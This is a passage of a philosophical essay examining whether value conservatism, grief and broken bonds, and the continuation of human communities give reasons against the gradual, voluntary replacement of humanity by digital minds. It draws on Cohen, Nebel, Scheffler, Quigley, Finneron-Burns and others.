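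Perhaps people love humanity itself. Grau includes groups, such as a nation or a culture, among the things that people can love. He also imagines a collector who values the whole set of guitars that Jimi Hendrix owned. She would happily accept one of them in place of another, but not a newly made copy, because Hendrix never played it. In the same way, someone might not mind which humans exist in 2200 but care very much that there are some. That person would have to say why digital minds do not belong to the set, since humans will have made them and may have taught them much of what they know. They would also need a reason to keep an existing thing when something better could replace it, and value conservatives claim that we have one. But unlike Ben, humanity would last without replacement, and gradual replacement would end it.

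## Reasons to keep valuable things that already exist

The best-known value conservative is G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher at Oxford. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better statue only by melting down a fine one it already owns. Cohen thinks anyone who happily agreed would be valuing the old statue's beauty but not the statue itself.

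Cohen opposes any theory on which valuable things "matter only because of the value that they bear". Utilitarianism is such a theory, and Diotima's teaching about beauty comes close to being one. He thinks we should care about a beautiful statue itself and not just about its beauty. Although you might decide to keep a picture on the wall until something better comes along, you can't decide to cherish it only until then.

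An opponent of replacement could use this idea. On an additive view, the loss of humanity no longer matters once digital minds have more well-being than humans would have had. If Cohen is right, we still have some reason to regret the loss, and to accept a somewhat less valuable world to avoid it. Cohen calls conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things.

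### Cohen's three grounds

Cohen thinks that some things have personal value. *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (Matthes 2013) quotes his example of an eraser he had carried for his whole academic career. He would have hated to lose it, even if he could have replaced it with one of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. Other people had no reason to keep it except for his sake. Of Cohen's three grounds for keeping existing valuable things, personal value is the closest to the love that makes people refuse a substitute for a friend.

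Other things, such as great paintings, have what Cohen calls particular value. He thinks everyone has a reason to preserve an existing painting as the particular valuable thing it is, including people who have never seen it. He discusses this reason more than any other, and it is the most useful one against gradual replacement, because gradual replacement need not take away anything that a living person is attached to.

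Cohen also thinks that people must accept some things as given, and he finds an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, mentions Cohen's example of a man who slowly replaces his body parts with artificial ones. Shiller proposes something similar for a whole species. But people are glad to have artificial hips, so the objection must be to replacing everything, or to replacing parts that work well. Shiller would say that bodies that age and minds that torment themselves do not work well. Cohen discusses this reason only briefly, and even if people must accept some things as given, human nature may not be one of them.

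### Three versions of conservatism

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions of the view, which differ about what we should preserve and why.

- Existential conservatism, which Nebel attributes to Cohen: if an existing thing is valuable independently of its consequences, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
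- Attitudinal conservatism, which he attributes to Samuel Scheffler: if we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
- Object-affecting conservatism, Nebel's own view: if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because that is good for it, even when something no less worth caring about could replace it.

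Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he doubts that this is enough to support a conservative bias. Suppose a woman treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana. She loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses, which is equally valuable in the same way. She may not mind much, even though she never thought of the first dress as a mere container for value.

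Existential conservatism also seems to protect too much. A sandcastle can be beautiful, but we have no reason to preserve it for ever, even if we could. If we let the tide take it because a permanent sandcastle would lose some of its charm, we are acting for the sake of its value, whereas Cohen wants us to care about the sandcastle itself. Similarly, someone enjoying a piece of chocolate has no reason to prolong that pleasure if she could have a better one instead.

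Nebel's last counterexample is about the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which has not survived. In the example, we have a forgery of it by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and we could recover the original by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks we should, but existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the forgery, because it is the one that exists.

Attitudinal conservatism does better with these cases. Scheffler holds that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that nobody can be attached to something that does not exist yet. People who love a sandcastle love it partly as something that will not last. People do not become attached to passing sensations, and they may stay attached to something they have lost and feel nothing for its replacement.

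A problem with this view is that it gives people no reason to preserve what they do not value. Nebel does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it, even to make room for something he would value. He also thinks we should not destroy a wilderness that nobody has ever visited just to create a more beautiful one.

Nebel thinks that people are worth caring about for their own sakes, so we have reason to want things to go well for them. If value were instead like mass, we could replace a person with someone whose life contained as much good and lose nothing, just as we lose no mass when we replace one three-gram object with another. Death is usually bad for a person, which gives us a reason to prevent it. But many philosophers hold that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If they are right,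 we have no similar reason to create a possible person for her own sake.

Nebel is inclined to extend his principle to works of art, ecosystems and friendships. He says that breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and that ending the friendship is worse for it. A sceptic may think that "bad for the friendship" only means bad for the friends. Nebel does not insist on the wider view, and someone who believes that only sentient beings can fare well or badly could restrict the principle to them. The principle does not protect pleasures, because we care about pleasure for the sake of whoever feels it.

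Quigley objects that Nebel makes the *Poetics* case too easy by assuming that Averroes's book is less worth caring about than Aristotle's. If the two books were equally good, object-affecting conservatism would not clearly favour the original.

### Mirrored histories and attachment

The philosopher David O'Brien argues in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) that Cohen's examples do not favour conservatism over ordinary theories of value, but that another example does. Quigley describes a simplified version of that example, in which time has no beginning or end. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Neither history has more of the thing, but only the first includes its destruction. Anyone who prefers the second seems to think that an ending is bad in a way that a late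 beginning is not.

Quigley grants this may be a genuine conservative intuition, but he doubts it explains the ordinary one. Cohen thought every sane person is conservative to some degree, yet a sane person might think neither of the two histories is better.

In Quigley's own account, people become attached to a house or a car by putting time and attention into it until it becomes part of their lives, and losing it hurts them. That harm is a reason to favour something people are attached to over something nobody is attached to yet. Attachments usually fade after a loss, so there may be a strong reason to restore a house that burned down last month and hardly any to restore one that burned down a century ago. He thinks the tendency to become attached is itself worth having, because people who always want something better tend to be unhappy.

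On this account, conservatism does not have to conflict with maximizing value, because the total can include both the pain of losing things and the good of being able to settle for what one has. But this makes the view easier for Shiller to accept. If a gradual replacement caused little pain because people had time to get used to it, Quigley's reasons against it would be weak.

### The reversal test

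People tend to prefer whatever is already the case. In experiments, subjects choose an option more often when the experimenters describe it as the current state of affairs. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for when this bias is irrational, which Nebel (2015) restates in a slightly more general form in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. If someone opposes changing something in one direction and also opposes changing it in the other, she needs to explain why neither change would improve it. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect an irrational bias.

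Bostrom and Ord applied their reversal test to people who oppose making humans more intelligent. Most of those people would also oppose making humans less intelligent, but it would be surprising if humans happened to be exactly as intelligent as they should be. The same test applies to replacing humanity. Someone who objects to successors with much better lives would presumably also object to successors with worse lives, and it would be just as surprising if human lives could not be improved on.

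Nebel replies that a conservative can pass the test without believing that things are already at their best, because a change in either direction might damage something valuable that already exists, such as a culture or a way of life. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may outweigh the damage. He also does not think we have a reason to keep everything as it is. If a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left is not valuable in itself. In the biblical story of Job, by contrast, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret what happened.

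Nebel shows that conservatism can justify some preferences for the status quo, but he does not try to show that conservatism is true. Matthew Adelstein argues in *Against Conservatism About Value* that we should distrust the intuitions behind conservatism, because people irrationally favour the status quo and so we would expect them to have these intuitions even if conservatism were false.

The objection that preferring what already exists is status quo bias is serious, but its strength depends on the case. Few people would tell Job that grieving for his dead children is the same mistake as staying with a bad electricity supplier. However, most of us have never thought much about whether better beings should succeed humanity, and our reluctance to see humanity replaced could easily come from familiarity with a world full of humans. Job's grief is also for particular children he knew, so it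 gives weaker support to the idea that we have reason to preserve things that nobody loves.

### Whether the badness of a loss lasts

Adelstein also poses a dilemma about how long a loss stays bad. Suppose a loss is bad only when it happens, replacing a child counts for −1,000 at that moment, and the new child would be better off by 1,500. Then the parents should agree to the exchange, which conservatives would presumably reject.

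The loss may instead be bad for as long as the original would have lasted. Adelstein imagines a person who would live for ever. After a hundred years a slightly happier person replaces her, a still happier one follows a hundred years later, and so on. If each replacement makes the world worse, the world ends up worse than it started, although the people in it are far happier than the original person ever was. Suppose her life is worth 10 a year, each successor's life is worth 1 a year more than the last, and each loss counts for −2 a year for ever. After a hundred replacements, the living person's life is worth 110 a year, but the losses count for −200 a year, so the total is −90 a year.

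One of Adelstein's readers answers that conservatives should be moderates, who can accept that a big enough improvement justifies a replacement and deny only that a marginal one does. This seems a good answer about statues. It does not explain why the parents should refuse, but their love for the child gives them reasons of their own.

The long chain of replacements is a harder problem, because refusing each small improvement can mean refusing an enormous one. A conservative could deny that the losses add up, perhaps because the bias concerns how to treat whatever exists now and does not rank whole histories. At the start, she could agree to exchange the immortal for someone eleven times better off, since this involves only one loss. Later, she would have a reason to protect whoever was then alive from being replaced by someone slightly happier. Nebel defends preferences that depend on a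 starting point, drawing on the philosopher Larry Temkin's doubts about whether "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Favoring valuable things that already exist has an odd result when applied to humanity. Someone with this preference might refuse to let slightly better minds replace humans, and refuse each later replacement by slightly better minds, yet accept replacing humans directly with the much better minds at the end of the series.

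### What would replacement destroy?

All three versions protect things that already exist, so an opponent of gradual replacement has to find an existing thing that would be lost. Gradual replacement would not shorten the lives of people alive now, who are the most obvious candidates.

Cohen's bias covers future things as well as present ones, but only if they will exist whatever we choose, as Bader (2013) explains in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes Cohen's essay. Humans who would be born in 2200 only if humanity continued do not meet this condition. Bader also considers a case in which a thing will certainly disappear and we choose which of two others will replace it. He argues that Cohen's view then seems to leave nothing to regret as long as something fills the place, at least if the two would have the same particular value. The people alive today will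 certainly die, and the choice is between human and digital successors. If a digital generation would have as much particular value as a human one, conservatism about individuals gives us no reason to prefer the human one.

Friendships do not last much longer than people. On Nebel's wider view, we have a reason not to end Ann and Ben's friendship, but gradually replacing humanity would not end it.

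People have courted each other, brought up babies and grown old with friends for thousands of years, and these practices have lasted longer than any one person's life. Nebel argues that we need not regret the end of a particular pleasant sensation, but that losing the capacity for sexual pleasure would be regrettable in itself, even if people gained better intellectual pleasures. Likewise, it might be a loss if human ways of loving ended, even if the digital minds who replaced humans loved each other more wisely.

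Conservatism gives a stronger reason to keep human friendship than variety does. New kinds of digital friendship might add more variety for the same resources, but none of them exists yet, so the conservative's reason to keep human friendship is not also a reason to create them.

Designers could also preserve human ways of loving in digital minds by letting them have children and grow old. Similarly, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's conservatism gives no sweeping objection to human enhancement, and may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable about humans. If growing old with someone requires a biological body, only humans or other animals can do it, but a few thousand people might be enough to keep the practice alive.

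### Humanity as the thing to preserve

Humanity itself is the most promising candidate, because it already exists and gradual replacement would end it. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that its survival would allow more happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to this value.

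Digital minds could have the happy lives that future people would have had, so the value of those lives does not count against replacement. Frick prefers a different reason for humanity to continue, its final value, which might count against replacement. This reason does not require there to be as many humans as possible, only that humanity continue. But final value is not enough to rule out replacement. Suppose that humanity has final value because its members can reason, make art and love one another. Digital minds that could do all this might form a community with as much final value, or more. To explain why we should keep humanity, and not just ensure that some such community exists, we also need Cohen's distinction between value and the thing that has it.

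Existential conservatism applies most directly to humanity. If humanity exists and has final value, everyone has some reason to preserve it, whether or not they care about it. Unlike a sandcastle, which is meant to be temporary, humanity was not designed to last for a particular time. So a critic could not show that humanity is more like a sandcastle than a painting just by pointing out that every species dies out eventually.

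On Nebel's view, we would also have to ask whether surviving is good for humanity. He thinks that things can go well or badly even for the Nazi Party, though we have no reason to want them to go well for it. He could presumably say that things can go well or badly for humanity too. He also allows that a musical performance can be complete, so that prolonging it would do it no good. Shiller might call a peaceful succession the proper end of human history, but it is unclear why one time to stop would be more proper than another. And since humanity can survive only if people have children, some of them would have to have children at least partly for humanity's sake, which most parents would find a strange motive.

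Attitudinal conservatism gives a reason to resist replacing humanity only to people who value humanity, as Scheffler thinks many do when they worry about future generations. Someone who regards digital minds as humanity's natural heirs may feel no such attachment. It is also doubtful whether anyone can be attached to humanity in the way Scheffler's account requires, since a person can know her family and her town well, but hardly eight billion people. And if people gradually stopped caring about the end of humanity as its population shrank, the reason would disappear.

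It is also unclear how much humanity could change and still be humanity. Cohen wanted to preserve All Souls, his Oxford college, although all its fellows leave or die and others replace them. Nebel imagines the college admitting undergraduates, hosting children's birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock record label. The college might keep its name, but a conservative would want to undo the changes. If digital minds took over human languages, festivals and family names, some people might say that humanity had gained new members, and others that it had become something else, like the college in Nebel's example.

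### How large a gain would be enough

Cohen did not say how strong the bias should be, and he asked readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths (quoted in Harry 2007, *The Truth in Conservatism*). Quigley suggests thinking of the bias as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is. Quigley calls someone who multiplies by 3 an extreme conservative and considers that view indefensible.

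These multipliers would not protect humanity from the successors that Shiller describes. With a multiplier of 1.2, resources should go to digital minds if they would produce over 20 per cent more well-being than in human lives. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the same energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life, which far exceeds even a multiplier of 3. The bias would matter only if digital minds used resources slightly better than humans do.

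Treating the bias as a multiplier on each unit of human well-being may be a mistake, though. If we care about preserving humanity itself, the benefit comes from its surviving at all, which need not take many resources. Suppose that digital minds would have 1,000,000 units of well-being a year if they had all the resources. Reserving 0.01 per cent of the resources for humans would reduce their well-being by 100 units a year. If humanity's survival is worth more than that, it is better to keep humanity, even before we count the well-being of the humans. But giving humanity everything would lose nearly 1,000,000 units a year, which only a very strong bias could justify. A conservative therefore has a good case for letting humans live alongside digital minds, but a much weaker one against creating digital minds at all.

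Adelstein's question about time affects whether later gains could make up for human extinction. If extinction were bad only when it happened, and counted for −1,000,000, a gain of 100 a year would make up for it after 10,000 years. If it were bad for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived, the total loss would grow along with the total gain, and waiting longer would make no difference during that period.

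Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, describes how someone who wants to maximize value could reach similar conclusions without any bias toward existing things. An old building's historical significance may make it more valuable than its replacement, in which case keeping it is the better choice. Similarly, one could count the value of human history in humanity's favor when comparing it with digital minds. Sass himself thinks we may have a stronger reason to preserve a historic building than to put up an office block of equal value.

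Matthes thinks that a thing is irreplaceable in a meaningful way only if no substitute could be valuable in the same way. A unique history is not enough, because everything has one, including a stolen umbrella that its owner is happy to replace. Humanity may well be irreplaceable in this sense, because its members are descended from the people who built the old cities and wrote the old songs, though digital minds whom humans had made and brought up would also have some connection to that past.

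### Protecting the successors

If existing things deserve protection, digital minds will deserve it once they exist. Bader thinks this is a problem for Cohen. He writes Δ(*x*) for the extra weight that a thing *x* gets because it exists, so that we should replace *x* with *y* only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*). Suppose that humanity is worth 100 and gets an extra 50 for existing, while its digital successors would be worth 120. Replacing humanity would then be wrong, because 120 is less than 150. But if the successors would get an extra 60 for existing, they would be worth 180 once they existed. It seems that any people left after the replacement should be glad it had happened.

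Cohen could refuse to count the extra weight of something that would exist only because we chose to create it. Bader replies that this weight would still count once the thing existed, so people would have to regret the replacement in advance and welcome it later. If we counted the successors' extra weight in advance, humanity's own extra weight would no longer give it an advantage, since the successors would total 180 and humanity 150.

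A hasty replacement could also rule out a better one later. Suppose that by waiting, designers could make successors worth 160, enough to justify replacing humanity, but instead they quickly make successors worth 120. Once these exist, the bias would count them as worth 180, so they should not be replaced with the better ones. Bader concludes that the bias is better explained as a kind of respect for existing things than as additional value. On that view, the digital minds would still deserve respect, but it would not follow that creating them had been right.

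Suppose digital minds replaced humanity long ago but kept some frozen embryos, and bringing humans back would require deleting some of the digital minds. Existential conservatism gives a reason to keep the digital minds but none to bring back the humans. On Quigley's account, there might be a reason to restore humanity if any digital minds were still attached to it, but that reason would weaken over the centuries as their attachment faded. On Nebel's account, the digital minds are worth caring about for their own sakes, which is a strong reason not to delete them.

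If humans and digital minds both exist, a conservative has reasons to protect both, because she favours valuable things that already exist. She could oppose deleting digital minds to give humans more land. She could also oppose letting humanity die out to make room for more copies of digital minds, since those copies do not exist yet.

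## The harm of breaking existing bonds

One objection to replacing humanity, more familiar than the conservative one, is that people would lose those they love. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which a species dies out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. People would lose friends only during the process, because afterwards there would be no humans left to lose them. The amount of this harm therefore depends on how humanity ends.

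### Counting the loss once

Suppose Ben dies at fifty but would otherwise have lived another thirty years, with Ann as his friend throughout. Philosophers who think death is bad for the person who dies usually explain this by the good things he misses. The book chapter *Posthumous Harm* cites a more general test by the philosopher Fred Feldman, under which an event is bad overall for a person if her life would have been better without it. By this test, Ben's death is also bad for Ann.

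Suppose Ann and Ben each have 300 units of well-being ahead of them, and each would get 60 of those units from their friendship. If Ben dies, he loses 300 units and Ann loses 60. If Ann loses another 20 to grief, the total loss is 380. Ben's loss of the friendship is already included in his 300, so we can't add it again. The harm beyond Ben's own loss is therefore the 80 units that Ann loses. If Ben had three friends this close instead of one, they would lose 240 units between them, nearly as much as he does.

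All of this is lost well-being, so a defender of replacement can include it in her calculation as a cost.

### Grief, friendship and frustrated wishes

A hedonist would say that the harm to Ann consists of losing the pleasure of Ben's company and suffering the pain of grief. Quigley also emphasises the pain of losing what we are attached to, and thinks people generally become open to a replacement only after grieving and going through a period of transition, though some never do after a traumatic loss. If the harm is mainly grief, it usually fades.

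Grief seems to be a response to a loss that has already happened. Suppose Ann's friend Ben dies, and a doctor gives her a pill that stops her from ever grieving. She would feel no pain, but she would still have lost Ben. In Camus's novel *The Stranger*, Meursault feels almost nothing when his mother dies, and few readers envy him. Or suppose Ben dies abroad and the news never reaches Ann, who goes on writing to him for years. She doesn't grieve, but she has still lost her friend.

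Cholbi, in *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, holds that we grieve for the relationship we had with someone before they died. He thinks that our sense of who we are depends on certain people, so that losing them can make the world feel alien, and that grief alerts us to this. Garland (2021), in *Exploring the Metaphysics of Grief*, argues that a bereaved person loses a conception of a life worth living that she shared with the person who died. If Ann and Ben had planned to restore an old boat and sail it round Scotland, Ann could still do this alone after Ben's death, but it would not be what they had planned. Garland thinks her account can also explain why losing a friend differs from losing a public figure.

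On these accounts, Ann has lost something even if she never hears that Ben is dead. Ann is also sorry for Ben's sake, about the thirty years he won't have. These accounts don't need to include that loss, because we have already counted it as a loss to Ben.

The harm might instead lie in frustrating what friends want for each other. Ben wanted to see Ann finish her novel, and Ann wanted Ben to grow old. His death frustrates both wishes, and on some desire theories this makes both their lives worse, whether or not anyone knows. If Ann later gives up the novel, that might be bad for Ben even though he is dead.

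The desire theory seems to make too many things bad for us. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that he recovers from an illness. If the stranger dies years later and we never hear of it, it is hard to believe that our lives have gone worse. A desire theorist could answer that Ben isn't a stranger to Ann, and that caring for him is part of her life. This is reasonable, but it means the friendship determines which frustrated wishes are harms. The frustration then seems to matter because of the friendship, which is what a list theorist would say.

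### When nobody is left to mourn

Now suppose everyone dies painlessly at the same instant. Ann and Ben never grieve for each other. If the harm of a broken bond is the grief people feel, there is no such harm here, only the loss of each person's future.

The result is the same if the harm is the loss of the friendship. Ann and Ben each lose 300 units, or 600 together, which includes what they would have gained from being friends. Assessing each death separately would give 360 each, or 720 in all, even without grief. But that would count the friendship twice, since Ben's death cannot deprive Ann of years with him that her own death has already taken from her. Billions of friendships would end, but their loss would already be counted in the lost futures.

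On the frustrated-wishes account, breaking a bond may do some further harm. A mother who knows she is about to die in a fire still wants her son to get out, though she will never know whether he did. If he dies too, her strongest wish is frustrated. But she wants him to live for his sake, not to have one more of her own wishes satisfied. His death matters to her because of what he loses, and the sum of harms already includes that loss, so the bond adds at most a little.

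Sudden extinction leaves no one to mourn, but that does not make it better than an extinction with survivors. After Ben's death, Ann has 240 units of well-being ahead of her, or 220 after subtracting her grief. Killing her too would spare her the grief, but she would lose the rest of her life.

Replacement would also probably leave mourners. If digital minds were good company for humans, as Shiller hopes, they would presumably miss the humans who died. A digital son whom Ann had raised would lose his mother, and he would know that everyone else's human parents had died with her. The humans would go unmourned only if the digital minds had never known any, perhaps because somebody had arranged for them to be started after the last human died.

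### Killing and forced childlessness

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses four reasons why human extinction could be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, make existing people suffer pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas.

Finneron-Burns approaches the question as a contractualist. On Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and the objections must come from individual people. She argues that only the last two of her reasons count for a contractualist. A friend's death clearly falls under them, since Ben could object to losing his life and Ann could object to losing him.

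If she is right, nobody can object to extinction on behalf of human children who will never exist. But for the same reason, nobody can use the main argument for replacement, which appeals to the good lives of digital minds that do not exist yet. One could argue that a contractualist should grant merely possible people a claim to exist, but possible digital minds would then have this claim too.

Killing people to make room for digital minds would cause every harm described so far. Killing them gradually would be especially bad for the survivors, who would lose one friend after another. Broken bonds strengthen the objection to killing, but the objection does not depend on them, since killing a hermit whom nobody knows is also wrong.

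On an additive view, even the harm of breaking existing bonds might not be enough to rule out killing. Shiller notes in a footnote that the reasons for replacement grow stronger because every later generation would also have the advantages. If eight billion people each lost 300 units of welfare, the total loss would be 2.4 trillion. Digital minds who produced an extra 100 billion units a year would make up for that in 24 years, and counting grief as well would only delay this. An argument against killing must therefore appeal to something other than the sum, such as McMahan's constraint or the contractualist's individual objections. Shiller, who rules out force, says his principle would support extinction only if humanity could die out "in relative comfort".

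In *The fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell imagines a substance that sterilises everyone in the world but does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", he writes, but the species would die out. No friendship would have to end early, but many people would lose something they wanted very much. By Feldman's test, missing out on a good counts as much as having it taken away, so a woman who would have loved being a mother would be worse off. She would lose the chance to form a bond, though, rather than an existing one.

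The distinction is less sharp for people who have been planning a family for years. Quigley thinks people can become attached to something that has never existed if they have imagined it in enough detail. His example is a person who has spent many years designing her dream home. He thinks it would be better to build her that home than a very different one that is slightly better, even if she would come to like the better one slightly more. A couple who have chosen names and moved somewhere with a garden may be similarly attached to the thought of a child. Giving them a healthier and wiser digital child instead would be a bit like giving the woman the other house. They might come to love the child deeply, as adoptive parents do, but would still have reason to resent whoever made the choice for them.

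Forced childlessness would also strain existing relationships. Friends and doctors would have to decide whether to report a secret pregnancy, and some marriages would end because of the disappointment. These harms are serious, but the main objection is that force overrides people's choices about whether to have children.

### The last generation

Shiller accepts that we might imagine the last humans as lonely and despairing, but he sees no reason they must be. They would have one another and "their artificial progeny". His proposal allows each generation to be much smaller than the one before. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

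Few people would notice much change at first, since many couples already have only one child. But an only child whose parents were also only children has no aunts, uncles or cousins. She might have to look after two parents and four grandparents, with no brother or sister to help her or share her memories of them. By the thirtieth generation, a girl would be one of about eight people her age in the world. She might become good friends with one of the others, but she would have very little choice.

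Old age would be harder still. People who live to ninety today usually outlive most of their friends, but they may have children, grandchildren and younger friends. The last humans would have no younger humans to turn to, and one of them would eventually be the only human alive.

Digital minds could make a great difference here. If they can be friends, as Shiller assumes, the last woman could have younger friends among them and bring up a digital daughter. They would not need to age, so she would be less likely to outlive them. An opponent who accepts that digital friendship is genuine cannot dismiss this as an imitation of company, but could reply that it depends on the digital minds being willing to live at a human pace and on someone making sure that they visited.

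Some relationships might still be missing. There would be no babies to hold unless designers gave digital children bodies. Older women now tell younger ones what childbirth was like, or how they coped when their eyesight began to go, and it is good to have someone who finds this useful. A digital daughter might listen with great interest, but not to find out what was going to happen to her. The last humans would lack these relationships even though nobody had taken them away.

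The last humans in Shiller's scenario could still have good lives overall. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman (2018) argues that having no later generations need not be bad, all things considered, for most people, because they could find enough other meaningful projects to compensate. He thinks it may still be appropriate to lament that nobody will follow. Shiller's last humans would be in a better position than people with no successors, since digital minds would come after them, though their projects might lose some of their meaning.

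The last generation would not have chosen to be the last. When most couples decide against having children, the few children who are born grow up with hardly any human friends their own age. But nobody has a duty to have a child so that somebody else's child will have a playmate. A contractualist would presumably say that people have a stronger objection to having to bring up an unwanted child than to having to make do with mostly digital friends.

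One argument against human extinction is that the last humans have a duty to humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if artificial intelligence replaces humans, even if the machines can do everything that humans can, and she thinks this would be no better than human extinction. She also does not count a few survivors who can barely sustain themselves as humanity, so humanity could end before the last human died. She points out that what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for individual people, and she is not sure that any value humanity has outweighs individual suffering. On her earlier contractualist view, the loss of civilization would not by itself make extinction wrong, so any remaining objections would have to concern what happened to the people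 alive at the time.

Broken bonds are therefore only a weak objection to a freely chosen decline. The main harm is loneliness, and good digital company could reduce it a great deal. The decline would probably not be complete, though, because some people would likely go on wanting human children however pleasant the alternative was. Unless someone pressured them not to have children, a small human population would remain, living among digital minds.

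### Living alongside digital minds

Coexistence does not require anyone to lose a friend, though it might weaken some friendships. If Ben spends every evening with a digital friend who is never tired or irritable, Ann may see much less of him. This would be a real loss to her, but people already suffer such losses when a friend marries or takes up a time-consuming hobby, and nobody thinks this entitles them to stop their friends from meeting new people.

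Coexistence also creates new bonds. Suppose Ann has become close to Mira, a digital mind whose partner, Theo, is also digital. The owner of the hardware then deletes Mira to make room for a newer model. Unless somebody restores her from a backup, Mira loses her future, Theo loses his partner, and Ann loses a friend, just as she would have if Ben had died. Deleting every digital mind at once would spare Theo his grief, but Ann would still mourn Mira.

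## Human communities and their continuation

A community, unlike a friendship, can outlast all its members. Suppose a town has had a choir since 1870. Everyone who sang at its first concert died long ago, yet it is still the same choir, and its present members would be sorry to learn that it would close after their deaths. Larger communities also include people who will never meet, such as Welsh speakers in Cardiff and Patagonia.

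Gradual replacement would let every human friendship last its natural length, but it would end choirs and languages unless digital minds kept them going. Opponents of replacement can therefore point to a loss even if nobody loses a friend, but they still have to show that digital minds could not be the next members of these communities.

### Goods that nobody has alone

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social. According to *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Rights*, he contrasts them with convergent goods, which we can break down into goods for individuals. A town's flood wall is a convergent good because its value comes from keeping each household dry. Irreducibly social goods belong to a group in common, or get their meaning from a background that its members share. Nobody could have the Welsh language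 alone, and a joke in Welsh is funny only because other people know the same chapels and songs.

A defender of the additive view can answer that Welsh is good because it makes its speakers' lives better, even though none of them could have this benefit alone. She could then count the language's value in the lives of its speakers, as she counts a friendship's value in the lives of the two friends. Even if this method leaves something out, it leaves out the same thing for digital minds, who could have languages and jokes of their own. Taylor had human groups in mind, but his distinction does not require a group's members to be human.

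Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has long worked in South Africa, bases a moral theory on ideas common in southern Africa, where people often say that a person is a person through other persons. For Metz, a communal relationship has two parts. People identify with one another, thinking of themselves as "we" and cooperating, and they show solidarity by helping one another for the other's sake. He thinks this combination is close to what English speakers mean by friendship. In his theory, acting rightly is, roughly, respecting people as capable of such relationships.

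In "An African Theory of Moral Status" (2012), Metz argues that the greater a being's capacity for communal relationships with us, the greater its moral status. A dog can receive our help and affection but can't share many of our plans, so it matters, but less than a person. On this view, a digital mind that could make plans with us and care about us would matter as much as a human.

The words "with us" do give humans a special place. Suppose some digital minds think a million times faster than we do and have no interests we could share. They might be devoted to one another but unable to relate to any human, and on this formula their moral status would be lower. That seems wrong, since their lives would be no different if humans had never existed. Metz's theory favours minds that can live with humans, whether or not those minds are human.

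### People who will live after us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how much our lives now depend on the existence of people who will live after us, which he calls the "collective afterlife". He asks us to imagine living a life of normal length while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks few of us would dismiss this because we wouldn't be there to see it, or weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and injustice to decide whether the asteroid was good on balance. Most people would be horrified, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist, for example, would have little reason to keep looking for a cure for cancer that might take fifty years to find.

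Some of this horror is about the sudden deaths of people we love. To exclude those deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but he finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread anyway, and that even books, food and sex might lose some of their appeal. Yet we carry on cheerfully knowing that everyone now alive will die, so Scheffler concludes that in this respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. He expects friendship to hold up better than most things in an infertile world, but notes that friends need interests outside the friendship, and that those interests might fade.

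Part of our concern for the future is about particular communities. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people maintain to preserve what they value for longer than a lifetime. He also thinks that the survival of her nation or people can matter to someone almost as much as her family's survival, even though she has never met most of the nation's or people's members. If she knows that her nation or people will survive, she can imagine a future in which she would still be at home. He says the future then seems more like a party she had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

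If Scheffler is right, human extinction could greatly harm the last people even if they had plenty of company. On the additive view this hardly matters, because the well-being of later digital minds would soon outweigh that harm. But Shiller wants humanity to die out in relative comfort, and the people in James's novel are not comfortable.

Nobody can test how people would react to a world without any future people, and Scheffler admits that he is speculating. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States, once had several thousand members, and the handful who remain still work and pray together. But they live among other people who will outlast them, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to having no one come after them.

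The speed of the decline matters too. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most of us are not troubled by an end billions of years away. Scheffler thinks we need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite period after our deaths, but not for ever. If humanity dwindled over a thousand years, people alive now might not despair much. The last few generations probably would, unless they thought of the digital minds as carrying on from them.

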